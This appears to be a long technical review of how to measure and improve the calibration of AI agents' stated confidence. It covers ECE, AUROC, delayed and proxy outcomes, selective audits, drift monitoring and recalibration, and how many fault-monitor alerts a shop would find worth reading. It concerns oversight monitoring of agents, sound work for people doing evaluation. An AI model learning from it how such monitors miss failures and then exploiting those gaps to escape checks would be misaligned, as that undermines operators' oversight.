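A low calibration error is weak evidence that an agent's confidence is useful. If the agent stated 50% every time, it would get the same calibration error and Brier score as it did with its real answers, though it would then be underconfident. If it always stated the 65% average, it would score better on both measures but wouldn't help staff choose which claims to check. In Manokhin's comparison of 21 classifiers on 30 datasets, a method that always gave the average rate ranked best for calibration and worst for telling cases apart.

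The last row replaces each stated level with its observed success rate, so 90% becomes 70% and 70% becomes 60%. This removes the penalty for miscalibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the claims stay in the same order. The Brier score of 0.223 is only 0.0045 better than stating 65% every time, so the agent's confidence contains little information even after correction. Staff who checked the 400 claims with confidence of 70% or less would find 170 of the 350 mistakes, compared with about 140 if they checked 400 claims at random. The Brier score is also slightly too favourable because the observed rates come from the same claims it is measured on, and a fair test would apply those rates to later claims.

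A system can also rank cases well but be badly calibrated. XGBoost, the boosting program that did well at flagging faulty runs, was significantly miscalibrated in 97% of Manokhin's tests, although it ranked cases better than about half of the other methods. An operator who reads a fault monitor's scores as probabilities should check their calibration as well as their ranking.

### Telling easy tasks from hard ones

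An agent's confidence can have a respectable AUROC just because some kinds of task are easier than others. Suppose the agent states 90% for all 500 tracking requests, of which 450 succeed, and 60% for all 500 refund claims, of which 300 succeed. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.70. But within each kind of task the AUROC is 0.50, so staff can't use the stated confidence to decide which refunds to check.

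How far a task has progressed can have a similar effect. In Hathidara's tests in three simulated environments, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.86, and it beat the trained agent's stated confidence in two of them. Hathidara therefore also compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step. A shop rarely sees the same claim twice, but it can calculate a separate AUROC for each type of claim, using only figures from the same stage.

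Counting every step separately also overstates how much evidence a log contains. If 50 runs have 20 steps each, the log holds 1,000 confidence figures but only 50 outcomes, because all the steps in a run share one outcome. Using one confidence figure per run avoids this.

### Outcomes that arrive late

The worked log assumes that staff know the outcome of every claim, which is rarely true. Suppose the shop counts each decision as right until a customer complains. If 30% of decisions eventually draw a complaint, and half of those complaints arrive within a week, then 85% of decisions will look right after a week, and a stated confidence of 90% will seem nearly accurate. Once all the complaints are in, the success rate falls to 70%.

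The shop can avoid this by scoring claims only when they reach a fixed age, such as 30 days, and by grouping them by decision date instead of complaint date. The same problem affects code changes, because a project may accept or reject one long after an agent submits it. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* therefore describes its acceptance figures as the state on its snapshot date, not as final outcomes.

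### Outcomes that stand in for success

Many operators use a proxy for success, such as a support ticket that stays closed or a good user rating. For coding agents, the proxy is usually automated tests. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four software maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by AI agents. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. This estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had adopted.

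The agents date from 2024 and 2025, so the share may have changed. It affects how well calibrated an agent appears. If an agent states 80% confidence and 80% of its changes pass the tests, it looks perfectly calibrated. If maintainers would accept only half of the changes that pass, its success rate is 40%, and it is 40 points overconfident. The right figure depends on whether the operator asked how confident the agent was that its change would pass the tests or that it would be acceptable.

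Acceptance by a maintainer is also a proxy. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 accepted changes meant to make software faster, and nine produced no significant improvement or made it slower. Similarly, a refund ticket may stay closed because the customer has given up.

User ratings come only from people who choose to leave them. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a live system where an estimate based on user ratings put the share of good answers at 34%, while a corrected estimate put it at 83%. This gap would arise if dissatisfied users were about nine and a half times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating.

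Their correction estimates quality for each topic and weights the topics by their share of all conversations. This helps if, for example, customers with delivery problems leave more ratings than others. It doesn't help if unhappy customers are more likely to leave a rating within every topic, so the researchers also use rough prior knowledge of how often each kind of user responds. In simulations, the estimates were off by 4 to 13 percentage points with this knowledge and by 22 to 33 points without it. An error of 13 points is almost as large as the refund agent's calibration error, so ratings are a poor basis for measuring calibration.

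Ratings can also penalise good behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in live use, reports that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but rewarded the final answer. If the shop's agent rightly asked for a photograph, the request might get no credit.

User ratings and comments are better used to find individual failures. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) studied cases in which a model could fix its answer only because a user had pointed out the problem. LLM judges often preferred a worse answer to the corrected one.

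An operator who uses an LLM judge to label outcomes can correct for its average error rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with two quantities, which staff estimate by labelling a sample themselves: q₁, the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and q₀, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true success rate is θ, the judge will report

p̂ = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀), so θ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

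Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct refund decisions and 30% of wrong ones, and the agent's true success rates are 70%, 60% and 50% for claims made at 90%, 70% and 50% confidence. The success rates measured by the judge would be 72%, 66% and 60%. The judge's errors shrink the gap between the top and bottom groups from 20 points to 12, which makes the agent's confidence look less informative than it is. Applying the formula to the measured rates recovers the true ones.

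*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because the denominator is close to zero. It also advises against assuming that a judge makes the same mistakes with every model. The judge's mistakes may also vary with the agent's confidence. If a confident explanation tends to persuade the judge, it will accept more of the wrong decisions in the 90% group, so staff should label a sample from each group.

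### Tasks that nobody checked

Operators often use confidence to decide which tasks to review. Kaddour and colleagues describe a system that sends solutions with low confidence estimates to human reviewers and accepts the rest automatically. This saves work, but the operator then mainly learns the outcomes of low-confidence tasks. The table shows what the shop would find in the worked log under different rules.

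| Claims that staff check | Number checked | ECE among them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 0.15 |
| Confidence of 70% or less | 400 | 0.075 |
| Confidence of 50% | 100 | 0 |

If staff check only the 50% group, the agent looks perfectly calibrated. But it is most overconfident in the 600 claims that nobody reads, which contain 180 of its 350 mistakes.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes a medical version, in which treatment decisions determine whose recovery doctors can observe. Results for those patients may not hold for the others.

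A small random audit solves most of the problem. Suppose staff check all 400 claims made with 70% confidence or less, plus a random 10% of the 600 claims made with 90% confidence. If only 70% of the 90%-confidence claims are right, about 42 of the 60 sampled will be right. A calibrated agent would get about 54 right, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the sample would reveal the overconfidence.

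To estimate figures for all claims, the shop has to weight each result by the inverse of its chance of review. If πᵢ is that chance for claim i,

success rate = Σ (yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ (1/πᵢ).

Each audited claim made with 90% confidence counts as ten claims, and each of the other audited claims counts as one. The weighted estimate of accuracy is (42 × 10 + 230)/1,000 = 65%, which is correct. Without weights, the estimate would be 272/460, or 59%, and the calibration error would be 0.09 instead of 0.15. The log should therefore include each claim's chance of review, so that the weights can be calculated.

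Weighting can't correct for claims that had no chance of review. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that cases on which people always make the same decision may never appear in the labelled data, so a model trained on the rest can only extrapolate to them. If the shop never audits refunds under £5, it can't later calculate how well the agent handles them.

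A review can also change the outcome it was meant to record. If an employee overrules a refund that the agent would have paid, the final result reflects the human decision. In the medical study, experts estimate what would have happened to patients whose outcome nobody could observe. The shop can similarly have reviewers record whether the agent's decision was right, before they change it. Ideally, reviewers shouldn't see the agent's stated confidence, since a figure of 95% might sway them.

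### Small groups from week to week

Calibration can change, so an operator has to keep measuring it, and the weekly groups are often small. If the agent states 70% for 25 claims and is perfectly calibrated, the standard error of the observed success rate is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 25) ≈ 0.092,

or about 9 percentage points. In an ordinary week the rate could easily be 60% or 80%. Bringing the standard error down to 3 points takes about 230 claims.

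This noise also inflates ECE, because the formula counts every gap as positive, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. A perfectly calibrated agent with 25 tasks in each of ten confidence groups, from 0–10% to 90–100%, would have an average ECE of about 0.06. *V-ECE* (2026) describes this bias, and *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) measures how it varies with the number of tasks and groups. A month-to-month rise in ECE may therefore mean only that the agent handled fewer tasks.

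The choice of groups also affects the diagram. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, and the results differed drastically between nine, ten and eleven groups. Their alternative merges neighbouring groups until the observed success rate never falls as confidence rises. For example, if seven of ten claims succeed at 60% confidence and five of ten at 65%, the method merges the two groups and gives both a success rate of 60%. It also draws a band around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated forecaster's results would stray by chance.

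Many language models tend to give their confidence in round numbers, which makes grouping easier because an operator can treat each stated figure as its own group. In one of Michael and colleagues' tests, 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were rounded, as were 61% of those from reasoning models.

Calibration can also be checked without groups. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) adapts the cumulative sum chart for this purpose. For each task, the method divides the probability of the outcome if the agent were miscalibrated in a specified way by its probability if the stated confidence were right, then adds the logarithm of the result to a running total. To detect an agent that states 90% confidence but succeeds 70% of the time, a failure adds ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 and a success adds ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25. If 90% is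 right, these steps average −0.12 per task, so the total stays low. If the true rate is 70%, they average +0.15 and the total climbs. The method needs only predictions and outcomes, so it should suit agents, although the paper demonstrates it on simulated data and an image classifier.

When an ordinary test is repeated, false alarms build up. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) proposes a monitor that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, such as 5%, however long it runs. The monitor detects only changes in calibration, so it would miss an agent that has stayed 20 points overconfident since launch. Farran tested it on numerical predictions in simulated data, and it may perform differently on yes-or-no outcomes.

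### When accuracy falls and confidence doesn't

A chart of average confidence needs no outcomes and updates immediately, but it can miss a drop in accuracy. For example, if a supplier changes its returns policy and nobody tells the agent, the agent may go on applying the old rules with the same confidence as before.

| | Average stated confidence | Success rate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
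| March | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| April | 80% | 65% | 15 points |

The confidence chart is flat throughout because nothing in the agent's instructions or in the customers' messages has changed.

Some models barely lower their confidence even when a task is obviously harder. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person died, and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables gave the true probability. For Claude Haiku 3, a model from 2024, each extra point of difficulty added almost a full point of overconfidence, so its stated confidence hardly changed as the task got harder. The reasoning models in the study adjusted much better, with an average of 0.17 points of added overconfidence per point of difficulty.

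Other measures that don't use outcomes can fail too. In a simulation of a mental health classifier, *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) found that precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but none of the monitors that used unlabelled data gave a reliable signal. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a method that estimates calibration from patterns such as patients' average risk scores. That method would presumably miss a change like the supplier's, which affects outcomes but not inputs.

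*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) separately tracks the average uncertainty of a model's predictions as it makes them and the model's calibration error as outcomes arrive. The shop would have good reason to investigate a sudden shift in average confidence, but a steady average would not be evidence that the agent is still right as often as before.

The second chart can show a problem sooner when outcomes arrive sooner. In the mental health simulation, a detector that received outcomes immediately raised an alert soon after the decline began. A one-week delay in outcomes delayed the alert by several steps of about 1.7 days each. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health care, the detector raised no alert before the simulation ended. The shop can shorten its delay by having staff audit a random sample of each day's claims within a day or two, without waiting for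 customers to complain.

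## Do agents know when they are likely to fail?

In most tests, agents overstate their chance of success, especially on hard tasks. Their ability to give higher estimates to tasks they complete than to tasks they fail has varied much more, from near chance on difficult coding tasks to quite reliable at the end of web research.

### Single questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, and most were underconfident on science questions, which were easy for them.

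LifeEval, the test in which models guess a person's age at death, isolates the effect of difficulty because only the person's details and the margin of error change. As the margin widened, the models' confidence rose, but by less than the true probability of being correct. When the guess had to fall within one year, their average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to fall within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

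Reasoning models did much better. Across the five in the study, stated confidence averaged 53.5% against a true 54.2%, with a calibration error (ECE) of 0.037. Across the six ordinary chat models, it averaged 66.5% against 52.8%, with an error of 0.150. The reasoning models' result is good, but they may have seen the life tables in training. The questions also include the margin, which makes their difficulty fairly obvious, while a refund claim has no such indicator.

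### Long tasks

Kaddour and colleagues gave three models 100 coding tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. A fresh copy of each model estimated the chance of success before, during or after the work. It could read the code but not run it. The table shows the average estimates, with the AUROC in brackets. Some of the estimates are calculated from the published overconfidence.

| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
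|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average is far too high, and most of the AUROCs are close to chance. Across all methods, 62% of the estimates for failed runs were 70% or more, while only 11% of those for successful runs were below 30%. Estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than those made afterwards, but 100 tasks are too few to confirm the difference. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's first AUROC, for example, is 0.50 to 0.75.

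The estimates fell as the models saw more of a run, but became no more informative. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through a run and 17% three quarters of the way through, and it fell slightly more on the runs that succeeded. All three models now have successors, which may do better.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten OpenAI and Anthropic models attempt 499 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified and re-estimate their own chance of success after every tool call. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. For four of the ten, the estimate after submission separated successes from failures significantly better than the first estimate had. Reasoning models did no better than the others, in contrast to LifeEval.

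Matsnev tested five models, including GPT-5.1, on shopping, household and website tasks, and asked for their confidence in three ways. Stated confidence exceeded the success rate with all three methods, but it often still helped to rank tasks by how likely the agent was to succeed. With the simplest method, GPT-5.1's confidence at the last step had an AUROC of 0.86 on shopping and 0.85 on household tasks, but only 0.42 on website tasks, which is worse than chance. When earlier confidence figures were kept in the conversation, the AUROCs were 0.81, 0.95 and 0.71 respectively.

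The study's main purpose was to get agents to ask for missing details. Matsnev removed details from half of the shopping and household tasks and had the agent rate separately how incomplete each request was. If the rating reached 0.5, the agent had to ask the user. Averaged over the five models, the F1 score for asking at the right time was 0.68 on household tasks and 0.46 on shopping, compared with 0.39 and 0.18 for the simplest method. GPT-5.1 still asked about only one in ten of the incomplete shopping requests.

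Asking for these extra ratings may lower task success. Average success was 28.6% with the simplest method and 27.0% with the separate rating, a drop Matsnev attributes to the questions using up some of the agent's reasoning. But each method had only about 2,500 runs, so the difference has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points and could be due to chance.

### Better results at the end of web research

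Li and colleagues' AUROC of 0.85 for final confidence on web research is an average over five open models and three benchmarks, with individual results ranging from 0.74 to 0.92. Treating any final confidence below 90% as a warning would have caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the warnings would have been right. Halfway through a run, only 64% of such warnings would have been right, barely above the overall failure rate of 62%.

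These agents were still badly overconfident. In runs of at least 11 steps, their average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

Confidence estimates made halfway through a run predict correctness poorly, partly because agents change direction. On BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, agents changed direction 8.5 times per run on average, so an early estimate often reflects a line of search that the agent later drops. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 before the last change of direction and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

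Agents changed direction less often on command-line tasks, where commands have lasting effects. On these tasks, three models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. These agents could run commands and see the results, while the assessors in Kaddour and colleagues' study could only read. That may explain some of the gap between the two studies, though the tasks and models also differed.

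Li and colleagues also compared two ways of acting on low confidence. In the first, they interrupted the agent during the run and told it to reconsider. In the second, they waited for the final answer and, if confidence was low, restarted the task with a warning that the previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, with both models tested and on all three benchmarks. The refund agent could be restarted in the same way if it stated its confidence after deciding but before paying.

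### Why the figures are too high

Difficulty is the best-tested explanation. In LifeEval, accuracy changed more than confidence as the questions got harder, which is enough to produce overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. People show the same pattern. It matters for agents because researchers usually choose hard benchmarks. The three coding models above, for example, solved only 22% to 35% of their tasks. A refund agent that gets 92% of routine claims right might be underconfident, so an operator shouldn't correct its stated confidence by subtracting the roughly 40 points of overconfidence found on a coding benchmark.

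Matsnev suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it rather than criticise it, but didn't test this. Kaddour and colleagues' results make this tendency unlikely to be the main cause of the inflated estimates, because the estimates were just as inflated before any work was done, and they came from a copy of the model that had not done the work.

A plausible-looking solution can still sway an assessor. In one task, the estimated chance of success before the work was 45%, with a specific concern that the agent would need a setting's exact name. After reading a tidy patch, the assessor put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed. Bias towards a model's own work doesn't explain the general pattern. In a test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

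Another explanation is that small risks accumulate. If an agent has a 98% chance of getting each of 20 necessary steps right, its chance of getting them all right is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. An agent that reports how sure it is of the current step will then overstate its chance of finishing the task. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) gives accumulating errors as a reason for studying whole runs, but its experiments don't measure how much overconfidence those errors cause. Errors also don't always persist. For example, web research agents often abandon a bad path.

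Differences in run length can easily produce false support for this explanation. Matsnev scored each run by the geometric mean of the confidence figures from all its steps. On household tasks, this score predicted success with an AUROC of at least 0.90. Replacing the confidence figures with random numbers worked about as well, because failed runs had more steps and the score falls as steps are added.

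Matsnev also quotes a survey in which Oh and colleagues write that stated confidence becomes more inflated as the context grows. The evidence for this is mixed. Confidence rose during the task for the Claude Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' study, but it fell for most runs in Kaddour and colleagues' study and on average in Li and colleagues'. In all three studies, the context grew as the work progressed, so their results don't separate the effect of length from the effect of progress. Adding meaningless filler of the same length, as Ding and colleagues did when they studied drift, would be a fairer test.

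### Recalibration on past outcomes

The cheapest remedy leaves the agent alone and corrects its figures afterwards. A common method, Platt scaling, works as follows:

1. Collect the stated confidence and the verified outcome for a few hundred past tasks.
2. Convert each confidence c to log-odds, L = ln(c/(1 − c)). Cap a stated 100% at, say, 99%, because its log-odds are infinite.
3. Find the values of a and b for which p = 1/(1 + e^(−(a + bL))) best fits the outcomes.
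4. Use p in place of c on new tasks, and check it against their outcomes.

In the invented log of 1,000 refund claims, decisions made at 90%, 70% and 50% confidence were right 70%, 60% and 50% of the time. Setting a = 0 and b = 0.4 converts the stated confidence levels to 71%, 58% and 50%. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that fixes a at 0 and fits only b.

Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling to reduce GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But recalibration doesn't improve how well the confidence estimates separate successes from failures, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58, and most of the corrected estimates must have been close to the overall success rate of 35%.

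Another option is to show the agent its own record. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding contracts in sequence, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could complete half of them, and left the earlier results in the conversation. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the offers and its profits had risen. GPT-4.1 barely changed and made almost nothing.

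Sonnet 3.5 had become more cautious but no better at telling which contracts it could complete. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, so the main problem was that they overestimated those chances. Adding a summary of recent audited decisions to the prompt might therefore make some models less overconfident, but it is unlikely to reveal which decisions are wrong.

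### Agreement between repeated runs

An operator can also run the same task several times and measure how often the answers agree. If the refund agent approves a claim in five of eight runs and rejects it in three, the entropy of its answers is

H = −(5/8) log₂(5/8) − (3/8) log₂(3/8) = 0.95 bits.

Eight identical answers give 0 bits and an even split gives 1. A high value suggests the decision could easily have gone the other way.

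Li and colleagues compared ten measures of this kind, using eight runs per task, with the confidence an agent stated at the end of a single run. Stated confidence was better for both models tested on two of the three benchmarks. On the third, expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, entropy was better, with AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.82 for the two models, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for stated confidence. Eight runs cost about eight times as much as one, so stated confidence is the better starting point for web research.

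Comparing repeated runs can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time, such as applying an outdated returns policy. The extra runs also need a test copy of the payment system, or the customer could get a refund from each run.

### Predictors that use the whole run

A run contains many clues to whether the agent will succeed besides its stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues compute 48 features of a run from the log-probability of every token the agent generates. They include how the model's certainty changes between steps, how much it fluctuates within a step, and how high it is at the start and end of the run. A logistic regression then converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability of success, using the same formula as Platt scaling. A penalty on large weights removes the features that don't improve the prediction.

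They tested the method mostly on agents that answer questions with tools, using older models such as GPT-4.1. Each cell gives the calibration error, then the AUROC.

| Questions | Stated confidence | Token probabilities at the last step, temperature-scaled | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts (SimpleQA) | 0.121, 0.66 | 0.071, 0.70 | 0.068, 0.75 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 0.454, 0.59 | 0.139, 0.61 | 0.102, 0.71 |
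| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656, 0.61 | 0.436, 0.63 | 0.031, 0.64 |

The whole-run predictor did best on every measure, and on SimpleQA it outperformed neural networks when only 100 to 400 runs were available for training. But it hardly improved the ranking on Humanity's Last Exam, where its very low calibration error probably comes largely from learning that most answers were wrong.

The method requires log-probabilities, which many providers don't return. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examines a predictor that instead uses the text of a run and the agent's behaviour. It processes a coding run as it unfolds and stops the run once the predicted chance of success or failure reaches 95%, which saves the cost of the remaining steps.

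### A separate model as assessor

Telling an assessor to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work is correct, lowered overconfidence for all three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study. In one case, the assessors reviewed a failed patch that added one line to a library catalogue. The ordinary assessor thought the addition was sensible and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting assessor followed the data further, found that a later function would leave out the new field, and gave it 25%.

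When most tasks fail, an assessor can also look better calibrated just by lowering all its estimates. In the bug hunt, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points on successful patches and 12 points on failed ones, so recalibration could have achieved the same improvement. Gemini lowered its estimates by 5 points on successful patches and 18 on failed ones, and Claude by 8 and 16. A useful assessor should lower its estimates more on failed patches, as these two did, but neither difference was statistically significant. The bug hunt cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary assessment.

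Consulting several models doesn't guarantee a better answer. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When they looked for bugs in the finished work, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. Agreement between models therefore doesn't justify skipping the human review that disagreement would prompt.

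### Training that rewards accurate confidence

Hathidara trained agents to state the probability that the current attempt would succeed. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely:

1. The agent makes six attempts at the same task and states its confidence c at every step.
2. Each attempt gets an outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and every step in the attempt inherits it.
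3. Each step earns a calibration reward of 1 − (c − Y)², which is 1 minus its Brier score. Smaller rewards encourage the right format and discourage the agent from always giving the same extreme figure.
4. Training reinforces each step according to A = (Y − Ȳ) + (r − r̄), where r is the step's total reward, and Ȳ and r̄ are the averages for the six attempts.

The experiments used the household simulator ALFWorld, the adventure game TextWorld and the simulated shop WebShop, all text environments. The main model was the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, from 2024. Hathidara first trained it on recorded runs, which raised the AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. In two of the three environments, this was still lower than the AUROC of the predictor based on step number and output length.

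Training on the agent's own live attempts gave a clearer picture. The table shows the results in ALFWorld for four variants of the reward.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20% | 19–20% |
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| AUROC, first step | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| AUROC between attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

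The large fall in calibration error overstates the agent's improvement, because much of the fall came from the agent learning to state low confidence. Failed attempts are long, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful ones. An agent that stated 5.7% at every step would have a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

The better ranking is more useful. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to 56–66%. Hathidara also trained a control agent only to use the right format, and it didn't improve, so the gain came from the calibration reward.

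The trained agent had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail, even at the first step, but not measurably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The training method partly explains this. When all six attempts at a task end the same way, training cannot teach the agent to tell them apart and can only move its confidence in that task towards the shared outcome.

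A refund agent with this training might learn that disputes over missing parcels usually go wrong, and send them to staff at the start. It would be less likely to notice that it was mishandling one particular dispute.

Results were more hopeful in TextWorld, where the AUROC between attempts at the same task rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the whole run. Live results in WebShop were inconclusive because the agent rarely succeeded. A 14-billion-parameter version of the model improved from 0.70 to 0.73 in ALFWorld, but on fewer test tasks. Each live version was trained only once, so retraining could give somewhat different figures.

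### After a change of model or task

A correction fitted to one kind of task can fail on another. Zhang and colleagues trained their whole-run predictor on SimpleQA and applied it to HotpotQA, a similar set of factual questions. Its calibration error was 0.070, slightly better than the 0.082 of a predictor trained on HotpotQA. But a predictor trained on multiple-choice exam questions had an error of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 0.031 for one trained on that exam.

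In that second case, the AUROC was about 0.64 either way. The transferred predictor still ranked the runs reasonably well, but its probabilities were far off. An operator could keep the predictor and recalibrate its output on a sample of new outcomes. Variety in the training data also helps calibration. A predictor trained on seven sets of questions had a lower calibration error on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, than one trained on GAIA itself (0.118 compared with 0.142), though it ranked the runs less well.

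A predictor of whether an agent will succeed may work for most models and still mislead an operator about another. Cao tested this on 4,989 coding runs by ten models on the same 500 tasks, training a predictor on some models' runs and applying it to models outside the training data. Calibration did not break down in general, as the error typically differed by only 2 to 4 points between two such models. But the predictor overstated GPT-5 mini's chance of success by about 14 points and Claude Opus 4.6's chance of failure by about 11, even after a correction for differences in success rates. Both errors persisted when Cao changed the training models, the tasks and the threshold. Cao could not reproduce them on a second benchmark, where the predicted probabilities for GPT-5 mini were never high enough to count as a forecast of success.

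| Remedy | What it needs besides ordinary logs | After a change of model or task |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Stated confidence and verified outcomes | Fit it again |
| Agreement between runs | Several new runs of each task in a safe copy of the system | Reuse the method, but reset the threshold |
| Whole-run predictor | Verified outcomes, and log-probabilities for some versions | The ranking may survive, but check the probabilities |
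| Separate assessor | Another model, with access to the finished work | Reuse the prompt, but measure its errors again |
| Outcome-based training | Access to the model's weights and many repeated attempts | Train the new model, and test it on the new tasks |

A team with stored confidence figures and verified outcomes can therefore start with recalibration, or fit a whole-run predictor if it has also kept the text or log-probabilities. Neither requires changing the agent. After switching models, the team should audit a random sample of decisions before relying on the old correction. About 200 would be enough to reveal an error as large as the one Cao found for GPT-5 mini.

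## How many alerts are worth reading in a live deployment?

Suppose a shop's agent handles 100,000 sessions a day, and 100 of them (0.1%) contain a serious fault such as a double payment. Pathak and colleagues tested their detectors on data in which most runs were anomalous, so we have to apply the detectors' error rates to the shop's traffic to see how many alerts would be real.

Their larger test set had 438 faulty runs and, given the 15% split, about 271 normal ones. XGBoost, which learns from labelled faults, caught 425 of the faulty runs, and its published precision implies one false alarm. SVDD, which learns only from normal runs, caught 422 and raised about nine false alarms. At these rates, XGBoost would flag about 97 faulty sessions and 370 normal ones a day at the shop, so about one alert in five would be real. SVDD would flag about 96 faulty sessions and 3,300 normal ones, so under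 3% of its alerts would be real.

The general formula is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of sessions with a fault, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. The table keeps each detector's r and f fixed and changes only π.

| Share of sessions with a fault | XGBoost: precision | SVDD: precision |
|---|---|---|
| 62% (the test set) | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| 10% | 97% | 76% |
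| 1% | 73% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 21% | 2.8% |
| 0.01% | 2.6% | 0.3% |

Which row applies depends on what the shop counts as a fault. If any wrong refund decision counts, the share of faults could easily be 10%, and most alerts would be real. False alarms outnumber real ones when the monitor is looking for rare, serious faults.

### A rate that rests on one false alarm

XGBoost raised one false alarm in 271 normal runs, a false positive rate of 0.37% with a 95% confidence interval of 0.009% to 2.0%. At the shop, the low end of that interval would mean nine false alerts a day and 91% precision, and the high end would mean 2,000 false alerts a day and 5% precision. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to be below about 0.1%. Demonstrating that with labelled data would take about 3,000 normal runs without a false alarm.

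The shop can get a better figure for the false positive rate without labels, though not for recall. Nearly all its sessions are normal, so the share the detector flags on an ordinary day is a close upper limit on the false positive rate. If it flags 467 of 100,000 sessions, the rate can't be much above 0.47%.

This assumes that the error rates carry over from prepared requests to live traffic, and they may not. Dubey's false alarm rate rose sharply when he moved his monitor to an agent with a different model. The rates also apply to single runs, and a session may contain several. With three runs per session and independent errors, XGBoost would flag 1.1% of normal sessions, or about 1,100 a day.

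### When an alert repays the time

An alert is worth reading if

pV > c,

where p is the probability that it is real, V is the loss that reading it would prevent, and c is the cost of reading it. Suppose reading takes five minutes and costs £3, and catching a fault saves £60. The shop should then read any alert with at least a 5% chance of being real.

| | XGBoost | SVDD |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per day | 467 | 3,400 |
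| Staff time per day | 39 hours | 285 hours |
| Cost per fault found | £14 | £106 |

On these figures the shop should read XGBoost's alerts and ignore most of SVDD's, unless a fault costs it more than £106.

Averages hide differences between alerts, so it is better to rank them and stop where p falls below 5%. The detector's own probabilities are far too high for this, because it learned them from data in which 62% of runs were faulty. The standard correction multiplies the odds:

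live odds = detector's odds × (live odds of a fault / training odds of a fault).

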